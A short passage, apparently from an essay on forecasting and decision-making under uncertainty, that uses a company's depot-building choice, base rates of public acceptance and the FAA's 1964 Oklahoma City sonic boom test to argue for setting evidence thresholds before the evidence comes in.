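The company should build ten depots if it thinks the chance of a ban is below one in four, and three if it thinks the chance is higher. Nobody can say whether the chance is 8 or 12 per cent, but the company should build ten in either case. A rough base rate from past cases, including IVF and other technologies that the public accepted despite warnings, may therefore be enough.

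Forecasters should also decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise they may explain away every bad sign or overreact to one bad poll. A reasonable rule might be to revise the acceptance figure when the answer to the same question, asked the same way, has moved by 10 points in two polls at least six months apart, or as soon as a government changes the law. Before its 1964 Oklahoma City test, the FAA could have stated what share of residents would have to say they could live with the boom for the test to succeed. If it had required 90 per cent, the 73 per cent it got would have counted as a failure.
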